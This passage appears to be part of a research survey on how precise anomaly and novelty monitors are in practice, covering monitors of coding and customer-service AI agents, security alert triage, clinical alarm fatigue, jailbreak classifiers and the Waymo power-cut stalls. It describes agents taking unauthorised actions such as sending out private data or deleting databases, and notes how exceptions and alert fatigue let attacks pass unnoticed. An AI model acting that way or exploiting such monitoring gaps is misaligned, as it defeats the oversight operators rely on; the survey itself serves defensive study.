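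A judge did much better on behaviour that is easier to see in an agent's actions. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on runs in which a coding agent does something unauthorised, such as sending out private data or deleting a database. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, flagged 95.4% of 108 bad runs and 5.6% of 108 clean ones. A set of 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the bad runs but also 78% of the clean ones.

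The judge's published precision of 60% is a projection for a set of runs in which 8.1% are bad. Only six clean runs caused false alarms, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%, and the precision from about 40% to 75%. Language models also generated the runs, which the researchers acknowledge are cleaner than real logs.

The last column uses the precision formula to compare all four monitors at the same base rate of one bad run in 1,000, assuming that recall and false alarm rates stay the same.

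| Monitor | Share of bad runs behind the published figure | Published precision | Precision if 0.1% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 50% | 83% | about 0.5% |
| Trajectory Guard | 46% | 94% | about 2% |
| False-success classifier | 7% | 50% | about 1% |
| StepShield's judge | 8.1% | 60% | about 2% |

Most of the apparent advantage of TrajAD and Trajectory Guard comes from the balanced tests. Trajectory Guard's results imply a false alarm rate of about 5%, almost the same as the StepShield judge's. TrajAD's results imply a rate of about 17%, if its published precision and recall both refer to anomalous runs.

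The false-success classifier and the StepShield judge look for failures that people have already described, through labelled examples or written instructions, so they do not detect novelty. Even with this advance description, nearly all their alarms would be false at a base rate of 0.1%. A novelty detector has the same problem and may also flag harmless runs because they are new.

Monitors for described failures also perform worse on novel tasks. When the false-success classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area brought it back up to about 0.8.

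These results do not show which approach is better, because the failures and the runs differ. On Trajectory Guard's altered runs, the best language-model judge had an F1 of 0.95, only slightly above Trajectory Guard's 0.92. But the good runs in that test came from the same collections as the training set, which favours a novelty detector. The 8,146 successful customer-service runs from the false-success study could provide a harder test. Advani could fix Trajectory Guard's threshold on its original data and count how many of these runs it wrongly flags.

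## How precise alarms are in live use

The precision figures for agent monitors came from sets of runs that researchers had assembled. In live use, the operator can't choose how many cases are dangerous, and someone has to investigate an alarm to find out whether it was real. Security teams and hospitals have long experience of this, but their precision figures vary widely, partly because they disagree about what counts as a real alarm.

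### What counts as a false alarm

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and investigates alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21 at seven of them. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a count. One survey respondent estimated that 1 in 100 alerts was genuine, and another estimated 1 in 4.

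The interviewees distinguished false alarms from what one of them called benign triggers. One described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off a false alarm because a crude rule flagged "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. A warning that a computer runs an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger. The warning is correct, but the company may have kept the old version because another system needs it. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of the alarms analysts called false positives were benign triggers.

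Most alarms about harmless novelty are also benign triggers, because the case really is unusual. One team investigated many unfamiliar network messages and found that colleagues had installed a new tool without telling anyone. An anomaly monitor would have correctly flagged those messages, but a safety measure triggered by the alarm would have interrupted harmless work.

Some operators want to know about harmless changes. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a detector on a live phone network. Engineers found its alarms useful as early warnings and as signs that the network had settled into a new pattern of normal behavior. Experts still had to separate large statistical deviations from problems that mattered to the business.

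### Fourteen million alerts at one research centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues report a much larger count in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They sorted network alerts by cause at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre with more than 17,000 users, from December 2020 to July 2022. Fixed rules raised these alerts, not an anomaly monitor.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
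|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The alarms' precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too. Most of the failed attacks were scans by outsiders looking for ways into the network, and the centre blocked these automatically. An operator who wants to know about every hostile act would use the higher figure, but one who plans to shut something down at each alarm would probably care more about the lower one.

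Even the 1,114 alerts overstate how many attacks the centre detected. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which probably account for nearly all of the 1,114. The first came after the intruder was inside. The network alerts could not have revealed four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine analysts. At one minute per alert, each analyst would need more than 25 hours to review one day's share.

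Yang and colleagues suggest also looking for unusual patterns among the alerts themselves. The server that the intruder took over raised 1,100 alerts in about four hours, while the average machine raised 0.14 in the same time. Flagging that pattern would give analysts one server to investigate instead of 1,100 separate warnings.

### Anomaly detectors on company computers

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five anomaly detectors on records from real customers of two security services. The detectors model how programs, files and network connections normally interact on a computer. In one case, an intruder had been stealing information from a Windows machine since before the researchers began recording. The researchers trained the detectors on four days of that machine's activity and tested them on one more. They labelled the malicious items using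 the names of files and programs known to belong to the attack.

| Detector | Malicious items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 3 of 16 | 7,200 | 0.04% |
| Flash | 4 of 16 | 6,122 | 0.07% |
| Orthrus | 0 of 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Kairos | 2 of 16 | 5,320 | 0.04% |
| Nodlink | 11 of 12 | 1,543 | 0.7% |

The counts are averages over ten runs, rounded to whole items, and Nodlink counts only programs.

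Because the intruder was present in the training data, the researchers also trained the detectors on records from a clean test machine. Nodlink's false alarm rate rose from 13% to 75%, and Kairos's from 26% to 95%, because most of what the customer's machine did was new to the detectors. An operator in this position has to choose between training on the machine's own history, which may contain the attack, and training on clean records from another machine, which leads to more false alarms on ordinary work.

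Nodlink did much better on a cloud server that attackers had taken over to mine cryptocurrency. It raised about 27,200 real alarms and 39,800 false ones, a precision of 41%. But the researchers had chosen a machine and a day on which an attack was under way, so about one item in eight on that server was malicious. Many alarms also concerned the same few programs running repeatedly. When Xiao and colleagues counted each program once, 112 were malicious and 321 harmless, a precision of 26%.

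Another test used a computer that was not under attack and whose activity changed every day. Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items over the following week. Orthrus flagged less than 1%, but it had also caught almost nothing in the two real attacks. Some false alarms came from activity that was new, such as the user downloading many images during an online meeting. But about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash came from activity that was already in the training data but rare.

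Grouping similar programs and dismissing the common groups cut Nodlink's false alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%. But an attack that runs the same program thousands of times, as the mining attack did, may also look common and so be dismissed.

### Ten investigations a day at Google

The strongest public case for an anomaly monitor in live use is Facade, which Google has run since 2018 to catch employees who misuse their access. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain that it does not treat an action as suspicious just because it is rare. It compares the action with the person's context, such as their job and the colleagues they meet, and in effect ranks events by a quantity called lift:

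- lift = P(action and context together) / (P(action) × P(context))

Suppose a chip design document accounts for 0.001% of all document views at a company, but 0.1% of views by chip designers and 0.00001% of views by payroll clerks. The lift is 100 for a designer and 0.01 for a clerk. Both groups rarely view the document, but only a clerk's visit is suspicious.

Facade also removes events shared by several people with similar colleagues, because they probably have a common business reason. For web requests and similar traffic, this cut the false alarm rate more than twentyfold at the strictest thresholds. Facade is one of the most precise anomaly monitors in use, and it leaves out an entire kind of novelty. It ignores the first time anyone opens a new document, because there is no history of previous readers to compare with.

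In one test of an anomaly detector, 15 employees simulated attackers by spending two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, while more than 100,000 colleagues worked as usual. If analysts investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would find three or four of the 15. Over two weeks that is 140 investigations, so about 2–3% would lead to a simulated attacker. There were far too many single events to investigate individually, and this result depended on combining each person's events from the past week.

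Google can handle ten investigations a day because it is a large company. Precision in ordinary use could be lower, since real malicious insiders are presumably rarer than 15 in a fortnight. It could also be higher, if some of the other investigations uncover real misuse. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade found several unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks, but not how many investigations that took. They also warn that Facade does not work for AI agents, which have no meetings or managers to provide context.

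### Anomalies as one piece of evidence

Other security teams have raised precision by requiring more than one sign of trouble. In risk-based alerting, each alert adds to a score for a user or computer, and analysts are told about that user or computer only when, for example, three different rules have fired in a day. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) collects reports from security centres that adopted this method. At one centre, the "true positive rate", which here seems to mean precision, rose from 7% to 33%. The centres reported these results themselves, and teams that saw no improvement may have been less likely to publish.

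*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that investigates security incidents for Microsoft's customers. It gathers related events, considers what kind of attack could explain them, and looks for evidence for and against. Unusual behaviour strengthens or weakens an explanation but is never enough on its own to confirm or rule it out. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct.

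That is over a hundred times Nodlink's precision on the information theft, but much of the difference arises because Microsoft's agent examines only incidents that other tools have already marked as a priority, so a far larger share of its cases are dangerous. The customers who chose to grade alerts may also differ from the tens of thousands of organisations that use the product.

Uber's monitor checks more than 10,000 AI agent sessions a day, mostly from coding assistants on employees' laptops. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model screens every session for suspicious signs, and a second investigates the doubtful ones with access to company policies, the source code of the agent's tools and descriptions of known attacks. Uber's analysts judged 34% of the monitor's alerts to be real threats, 17% to be correct but harmless, and 49% to be false. The correct but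 harmless alerts came mainly from Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alerts came from long sessions in which an agent worked through a large body of code, which is complicated but normal.

### Why laboratory precision does not carry over

On its own benchmark, Uber's monitor had a precision of 100%, with no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. That result does not rule out the false alarms seen in live use. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would still have about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms on all 260, and at 10,000 sessions a day it would raise about 100. Li, Hu and colleagues add that the benchmark was not meant to match the mix of cases in live use, and that many of the live "false" alerts were cautious referrals to a human.

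*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) lists ten mistakes that make security research look better than it is. One is testing only in the laboratory. Others include ignoring the base rate, using unrepresentative samples or unsuitable performance measures, and choosing settings in a biased way. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the full list.

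Unrepresentative samples are especially harmful to anomaly monitors because the harmless cases tend to be too simple. Xiao and colleagues examined a DARPA dataset that researchers commonly use to test such detectors. In more than 96% of its programs, less than a fifth of the recorded activity was new compared with the training data. On a real company computer, the same was true of only about 65% of programs, and in about 20% all the activity was new. Tuning a detector on the DARPA data therefore exposes it to little activity that is new but harmless.

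An unsuitable measure can be even more misleading. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) re-examined a detector called ThreaTrace, which had a reported precision of 93.8%. That figure counted alarms as correct if they were in the neighbourhood of an attack. Only 7 of the 994 alarms (0.7%) were themselves labelled as attacks. Counting nearby alarms is defensible if an analyst will search the surrounding area anyway, but a safety trigger that stops whatever it flags would have stopped 987 things that were not labelled as attacks.

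Moon and colleagues also found a case of biased settings, in which some researchers had used the test labels to pick the best of several model versions saved during training. When the labels weren't used this way, a precision score that runs from 0 to 1 fell by 0.16 to 0.33. The lower score is the relevant one for live use because an operator has no labels for future attacks.

### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have a similar problem with bedside monitors, which raise an alarm when a reading such as heart rate crosses a threshold. These monitors show how a large number of unhelpful alarms affects the people who receive them, although they are not novelty detectors. Clinicians call an alarm actionable if someone must intervene to stop the patient from getting worse. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable.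 *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives a brief drop in a patient's oxygen level as an example of an alarm that is accurate but not actionable, which is the medical counterpart of a benign trigger.

*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives estimates that 86% to 99.5% of clinical alarms are false, and intensive-care nurses deal with an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignore alarms or turn them off. This loss of responsiveness is called alarm fatigue, and US regulators have linked it to patients' deaths.

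*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* counted 6,571 alarms. Staff acknowledged or silenced 18.8% of them. More than 70% concerned the equipment, such as a sensor that had come off, and many stopped on their own within moments, so the low response may be sensible rather than a sign of alarm fatigue. Staff had changed the threshold from its preset value for only 1.9% of the alarms about patients' condition.

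Alarm fatigue means that a monitor's recall overstates the protection it provides:

- share of danger that gets a response = recall × share of real alarms that staff act on

The retailer's monitor has a recall of 75%. If staff act on 80% of the real alarms, they respond to 60% of the dangerous conversations. Suppose the engineers lower the threshold and recall rises to 85%, but the extra false alarms make staff careless and they act on only 60% of the real alarms. They now respond to 51% of the dangerous conversations, so the more sensitive monitor gives less protection.

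Security teams also fail to act on some alarms. In 2013, a new detection tool at the US retailer Target identified malware that was stealing customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may not have trusted the tool. Freitas and Gharib report that organisations can face up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them.

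Operators can also write exceptions to suppress false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how these exceptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there. An attack that fits an old exception will not trigger an alarm, and the same is true of an attack that resembles a reviewed case added to a reference set.

### Novelty alarms beside medical imaging models

Medical imaging looks like a promising place to measure the precision of novelty alarms, because a radiologist usually reads the same scan and can tell whether the AI model was wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting unfamiliar scans and gradual changes in the scans a hospital produces. Several other groups have proposed similar methods.

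Reports from working hospitals are much rarer. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into use, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, say they found few accounts of practical experience with monitoring such systems. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* likewise mentions only a few monitoring systems in operation. Part of the reason is the work involved. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* notes that hospitals currently check these models after the fact, against labels that radiologists must produce by hand. There seems to be no public figure for how often a novelty alarm in a working radiology department pointed to a scan the model had misread.

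### Harm classifiers and general-purpose assistants

A trigger that looks for a harm described in advance can be far more precise. After finding that employees were pasting passwords and access keys into prompts, Uber added a simple filter that blocks prompts matching the typical patterns of such secrets. It flagged 212 credentials in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. Six false alarms in at least 200,000 sessions is a rate of at most 0.003%, low enough to keep precision high even though such leaks are rare. The filter would miss an attack that contains no secret, so Uber also runs the slower monitor.

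Most harms are harder to describe than a password. Anthropic trained classifiers on written descriptions of permitted and forbidden content to block jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they made its models much more robust without refusing a significant amount of user traffic. Their false alarm rate depended strongly on the subject. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, which has much harder questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. A harm classifier therefore also flags some harmless questions, but they are ones that resemble the forbidden subject. It should not flag a question just for being unusual, such as one in Welsh about a sofa.

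A low refusal rate on real traffic does not reveal the precision, because somebody still has to judge how many of the refused requests were dangerous. It does set a ceiling:

- precision ≤ base rate / share of all cases flagged

If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a classifier flags one in 1,000, at most 10% of its alarms can be real. If a novelty monitor flags one in 100 requests in the same traffic, at most 1% of its alarms can be real, even if it catches every dangerous request.

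No AI developer appears to have published the precision of novelty alarms on a general-purpose assistant in live use. Measuring it would not be especially hard. A developer could run the monitor without acting on its alarms and have reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each. If three were dangerous, the estimated precision would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

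## What happens after the alarm: stopping, falling back and asking for help

A precision of 0.3% is high enough for some responses but far too low for others. An operator who only records each alarm loses almost nothing to false ones, but one who shuts the service down may lose an hour's business each time. A response can also become much more disruptive when many alarms arrive together, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

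### When acting on an alarm pays

Write p for precision, H for the harm that a response averts when the alarm is real, and C for the cost of responding. Acting on an alarm averts p × H on average, so it pays when

- p × H > C, or equivalently H / C > 1 / p

In the earlier example with a million cases and 5% novelty, 0.09% of alarms were real. To justify responding to every alarm, the harm averted by each real one would therefore have to be about 1,100 times the loss caused by each response. If half of the alarms were real, it would only have to be twice that loss.

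Suppose one leaked address does $5,000 of harm. The other figures in this table are also invented, but they show how much the required precision varies between responses.

| Response | Cost per alarm | Harm averted if the alarm is real | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation for later study | $0.01 | $250 | 0.004% |
| Delay the reply while a slower program checks it | $0.50 | $1,000 | 0.05% |
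| Have a member of staff review it first | $2 | $4,500 | 0.04% |
| Refuse the request | $10 | $4,000 | 0.25% |
| Shut the assistant down for an hour | $1,000 | $5,000 | 20% |

At 0.09%, logging, delay and review are worth their cost, but refusal and shutdown are not. Review has the highest average gain, about $2 per alarm. Refusal prevents only part of the harm because an attacker can rephrase the request and try again. Delay prevents no harm unless someone or something uses the time to check the conversation.

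Review can also raise precision enough to justify a more drastic response. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the 50 real alarms and mistake 1% of the 54,500 false ones for real. They pass on 45 real alarms and 545 false ones. That precision of 7.6% is more than enough for refusal but still too low for shutdown. Similarly, Uber lets its password filter block prompts outright but sends alerts from its less precise monitor to analysts.

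When the possible harm is enormous, the rule might require the operator to shut down at nearly every alarm. If each real alarm signaled a billion-dollar disaster, a $1,000 shutdown would break even if only one alarm in a million were real. Having to shut down that often would be a reason to doubt whether the service should run at all.

### The price of a busy reviewer

The $2 for a review assumes that somebody is free to do it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the rule for a language model that can pass questions to a limited pool of experts. If h is the probability that the model's answer is right, the model should pass the question on when

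- (cost of a wrong answer) × (1 − h) > marginal cost of a review

The marginal cost of a review includes the expert's time and the delay it adds for later questions. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $5 when there is no queue. The model should then send the experts any question it has less than a 95% chance of getting right. If a backlog raises the marginal cost to $40, that threshold falls to 60%. So the best policy is to accept riskier answers from the model when the experts are busy, even though the questions are no safer.

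Saketos and colleagues tested this on mathematical and medical questions. Taking account of the queue made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when questions piled up. They also found that a system learning from reviews can stop asking for help too early. It finds out whether an answer was right only if it passed the question to an expert, so a few lucky answers at the start can make it overestimate its accuracy and never discover the error. Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the system's accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

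### Learners that know what they know

A person's time would matter less if a system needed help only at first. Learning theorists have studied when that is possible. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that receives inputs one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and then see the answer. It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and the probability that it ever gives a wrong answer must stay below a small number δ.

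One such learner works whenever there is a finite list of hypotheses, H, one of which is true, and the answers it sees contain no errors:

1. It keeps every hypothesis that fits all the answers so far.
2. If the remaining hypotheses agree about a new input, it gives their answer.
3. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the answer and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong.

Each "I don't know" rules out at least one hypothesis but never the true one, so the learner can say it at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

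Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar with one troublemaker, who starts a fight unless the one peacemaker is also there. With three customers, Ann, Bob and Cy, there are six ways to assign the two roles, so the learner can say "I don't know" at most five times. Suppose Ann comes alone. Two hypotheses predict a fight and four do not, so the learner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, so Ann is the troublemaker. The next night Bob and Cy come without her. The learner has never seen this group, but both remaining hypotheses predict peace, so it answers. When Ann comes with Bob, the hypotheses disagree, and the learner says "I don't know" again. The evening is peaceful, so Bob is the peacemaker, and the learner can predict every evening after that.

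A learner that memorised each group would have to ask about every new one. With ten customers, that could mean 1,024 questions, compared with at most 89 for the learner that reasons from hypotheses. The memorising learner behaves like a novelty monitor, since it treats everything unfamiliar as unknown. The other learner asks about an unfamiliar case only when its hypotheses allow more than one outcome.

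The learner's safety depends on having the true hypothesis on its list. If Ann fights only on football nights and that hypothesis is missing, the learner may confidently predict a fight on a quiet Tuesday. The limit on questions still holds then. A longer list reduces the danger of wrong predictions but raises the limit on questions.

A learner that never guesses may also have to ask a very large number of questions. For rules of the form "A and B and C must all hold", with n possible conditions, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that isn't can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for 40 conditions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners between these extremes, which are allowed a few mistakes so that they can ask fewer questions. This compromise is reasonable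 for most of the retailer's questions, but not where a single mistake is catastrophic.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for settings where a mistake could be catastrophic. The agent has a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward the plan gets in any of those models, and follows the plan with the highest score. It hands the decision to a mentor if every plan scores zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

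This makes the agent avoid unprecedented events, even ones that nobody thought to forbid. For any event that has not yet happened, consider a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. No past observation can count against this model, because it has made the same predictions as the truth so far. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so the agent will not cause the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that

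- P(the agent never causes the event for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent gave this gloomy model at the start. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 for the guarantee to reach 99%. Events that take a long program to describe will tend to have a smaller w and need a still higher β.

The proof applies equally to harmful and harmless events. The retailer's first reply in Swahili is as unprecedented as its first leaked address, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to the mentor. However, the agent can still improve on the mentor without causing anything unprecedented. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives a higher reward, the agent learns to pick heads more often.

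Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The mentor must also be someone who won't cause the catastrophe. These results hold only in the limit, so an operator can't use them to predict how many questions the agent will ask in its first year. The agent also needs more computation than anyone could supply, except with very simple models.

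### Asking for help far from past cases

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) comes closer to a practical monitor. Its agent usually follows a policy learned from a mentor's answers, but asks for help when an input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent now proposes. The distance to the nearest such input is a nearest-neighbour novelty score with k = 1, except that it only considers inputs that had the same answer.

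They first prove that asking rarely is not safe in general. Suppose inputs fall evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't infer which one from the other sections. Each wrong action has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million inputs must guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. The small risks add up, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

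Plaut and colleagues escape this result with two main assumptions. The first, which they call local generalization, is that an action the mentor would take in one case is almost as safe in a similar case:

- |safety of the mentor's action at x − safety at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

The line of 10,000 sections also satisfies the first assumption, so that assumption isn't enough on its own. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Under both assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's falls towards zero as runs get longer, and so does the share of inputs on which it asks for help.

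That agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to an agent that must also earn a high reward in a world where some errors are permanent. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent that can learn only by trying has no way to tell which is which before it commits, but it can find out by asking a mentor once.

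Requests for help can take a very long time to become rare. In the 2024 paper, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of inputs where the agent asks for help falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of inputs and n the number of features. Halving that limit takes about a thousand times as many inputs with two features, and about four trillion times as many with ten. A real agent might ask much less often than the limit allows, but language monitors use far more than ten features.

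The guarantee also depends on how widely the inputs are spread. One part of the limit grows with the spread to the power n, where n is the number of features, so doubling the spread with ten features multiplies that part by 1,024. In an open world the spread keeps growing as new products, languages and tools appear, and if it grows fast enough, questions are no longer guaranteed to become rare. On traffic like Arena's, an agent that asked about every unfamiliar prompt would still be asking about most prompts after months.

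All of these learners also have a mentor who answers immediately. The proofs limit the total number of questions, or how often the agent asks in the long run, but not how many agents ask at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the taxis may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number, and cars waited in place for answers.

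The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the failure was not a general inability to handle them. Waymo says the spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to congestion on already overloaded streets. City officials quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times, so fewer separate cars may have stalled.

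The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the power cut, which in turn had made the cars stop.

The city struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. Its emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

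Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation supports that view. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and that they had worked in smaller outages. It said it would refine them to match its current scale and give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively.

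This may well be the right change, but it also removes some protection. Waymo has not said how often the person who answered a request told the car to do something different. If that almost never happened, the checks had very low precision and removing them loses little protection. If it happened at one junction in fifty, the cars will now cross some of those junctions without help.

### Why all the requests came at once

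A cautious rule can work for years and then fail within minutes because requests for help queue for a limited number of operators. Suppose each of a fleet's 1,000 vehicles asks for help once an hour and needs one minute of an operator's time. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, and an operator can do 60, so the fleet needs about 17 operators who are always busy.

Requests don't arrive evenly, so the company would want some spare operators. If the requests are independent, 30 operators would be enough in about 999 minutes out of 1,000, because when one car needs help, most of the others usually don't. During a power cut, the requests are no longer independent, because many cars need help at once. If every car requests help twenty times as often, there are 20,000 minutes of work an hour, and the fleet needs about 330 operators.

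With only 17 operators, the fleet soon comes to a halt. Each vehicle now drives for about three minutes before it needs help. After the first three minutes, about 600 of the 1,000 vehicles have stopped. The queue levels off only because stopped vehicles do not ask again:

- time per cycle = vehicles / requests answered per minute = 1,000 / 17 ≈ 59 minutes
- waiting time = 59 − 3 minutes of driving − 1 minute of help ≈ 55 minutes

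At any moment about 50 vehicles are moving. With 30 operators, the wait would still be about 29 minutes, so spare capacity that handles random variation well helps little when alarms share a cause. The number of operators per vehicle matters much more than fleet size. In a trial with 100 vehicles and 20 operators, the wait under the same conditions would be only about one minute, which could make the rule look safe.

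Waymo's staffing is low enough for this to matter. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If every vehicle made a one-minute request at once, the last would wait about 43 minutes. This calculation doesn't estimate waits during the power cut, which affected only one city, and Waymo has not published how long a typical request takes. At the city's hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose the ratio of operators to vehicles or how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. In a report, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a similar lack of openness across the industry.

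The queue can also get worse than calculated. Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator who answered requests in order might release a car that had nowhere to go. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for prioritizing requests, though this was speculation about this case.

Alarms that share a cause may need only one decision. An operator could tell all 1,000 cars at once how to treat dark traffic signals that evening, much as an analyst could investigate one server instead of its 1,100 alerts. But a mistake in the instruction would affect every car. A company could try it on a few cars first, or apply it only at simple junctions and leave the difficult ones to operators.

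### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers often choose stopping as the fallback because a stopped machine seems unable to do further harm. This assumes that C in the cost rule is small and fixed, but during the power cut it was neither. One car that pauses at a junction for ten seconds inconveniences a few drivers, but hundreds that pause for many minutes can block an ambulance. A threshold set by studying one car at a time will therefore trigger too many stops when a whole fleet is in trouble.

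Where a machine stops also matters. When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that this term needs a minimum standard, and that a car should not qualify if it pauses in a lane with moving traffic in a way a human driver would not. Pulling over takes longer and requires the car to keep driving under uncertainty, but it leaves the road open.

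Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's order from one database to another and has deleted the old record but not yet written the new one. If an alarm stops the agent at that point, the order is lost, even if the alarm was false. Designers could let the agent finish or undo the current step before it stops, unless that step triggered the alarm.

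The event that makes a system need help may also prevent it from getting any. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A car that has lost its connection cannot reach an operator, however many are on duty. A fallback that relies on a person therefore needs a backup that works when nobody answers, such as pulling over after two minutes without a response.

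Novelty monitors have a further problem because emergencies are unusual. A customer whose new lamp has started to smoke may write to the retailer in a way that no earlier customer has. The monitor will probably flag the message, and if the assistant then refuses to reply, it will fail the customer who most needs an answer. A much safer fallback would be to tell the customer to unplug the lamp and call the fire service.

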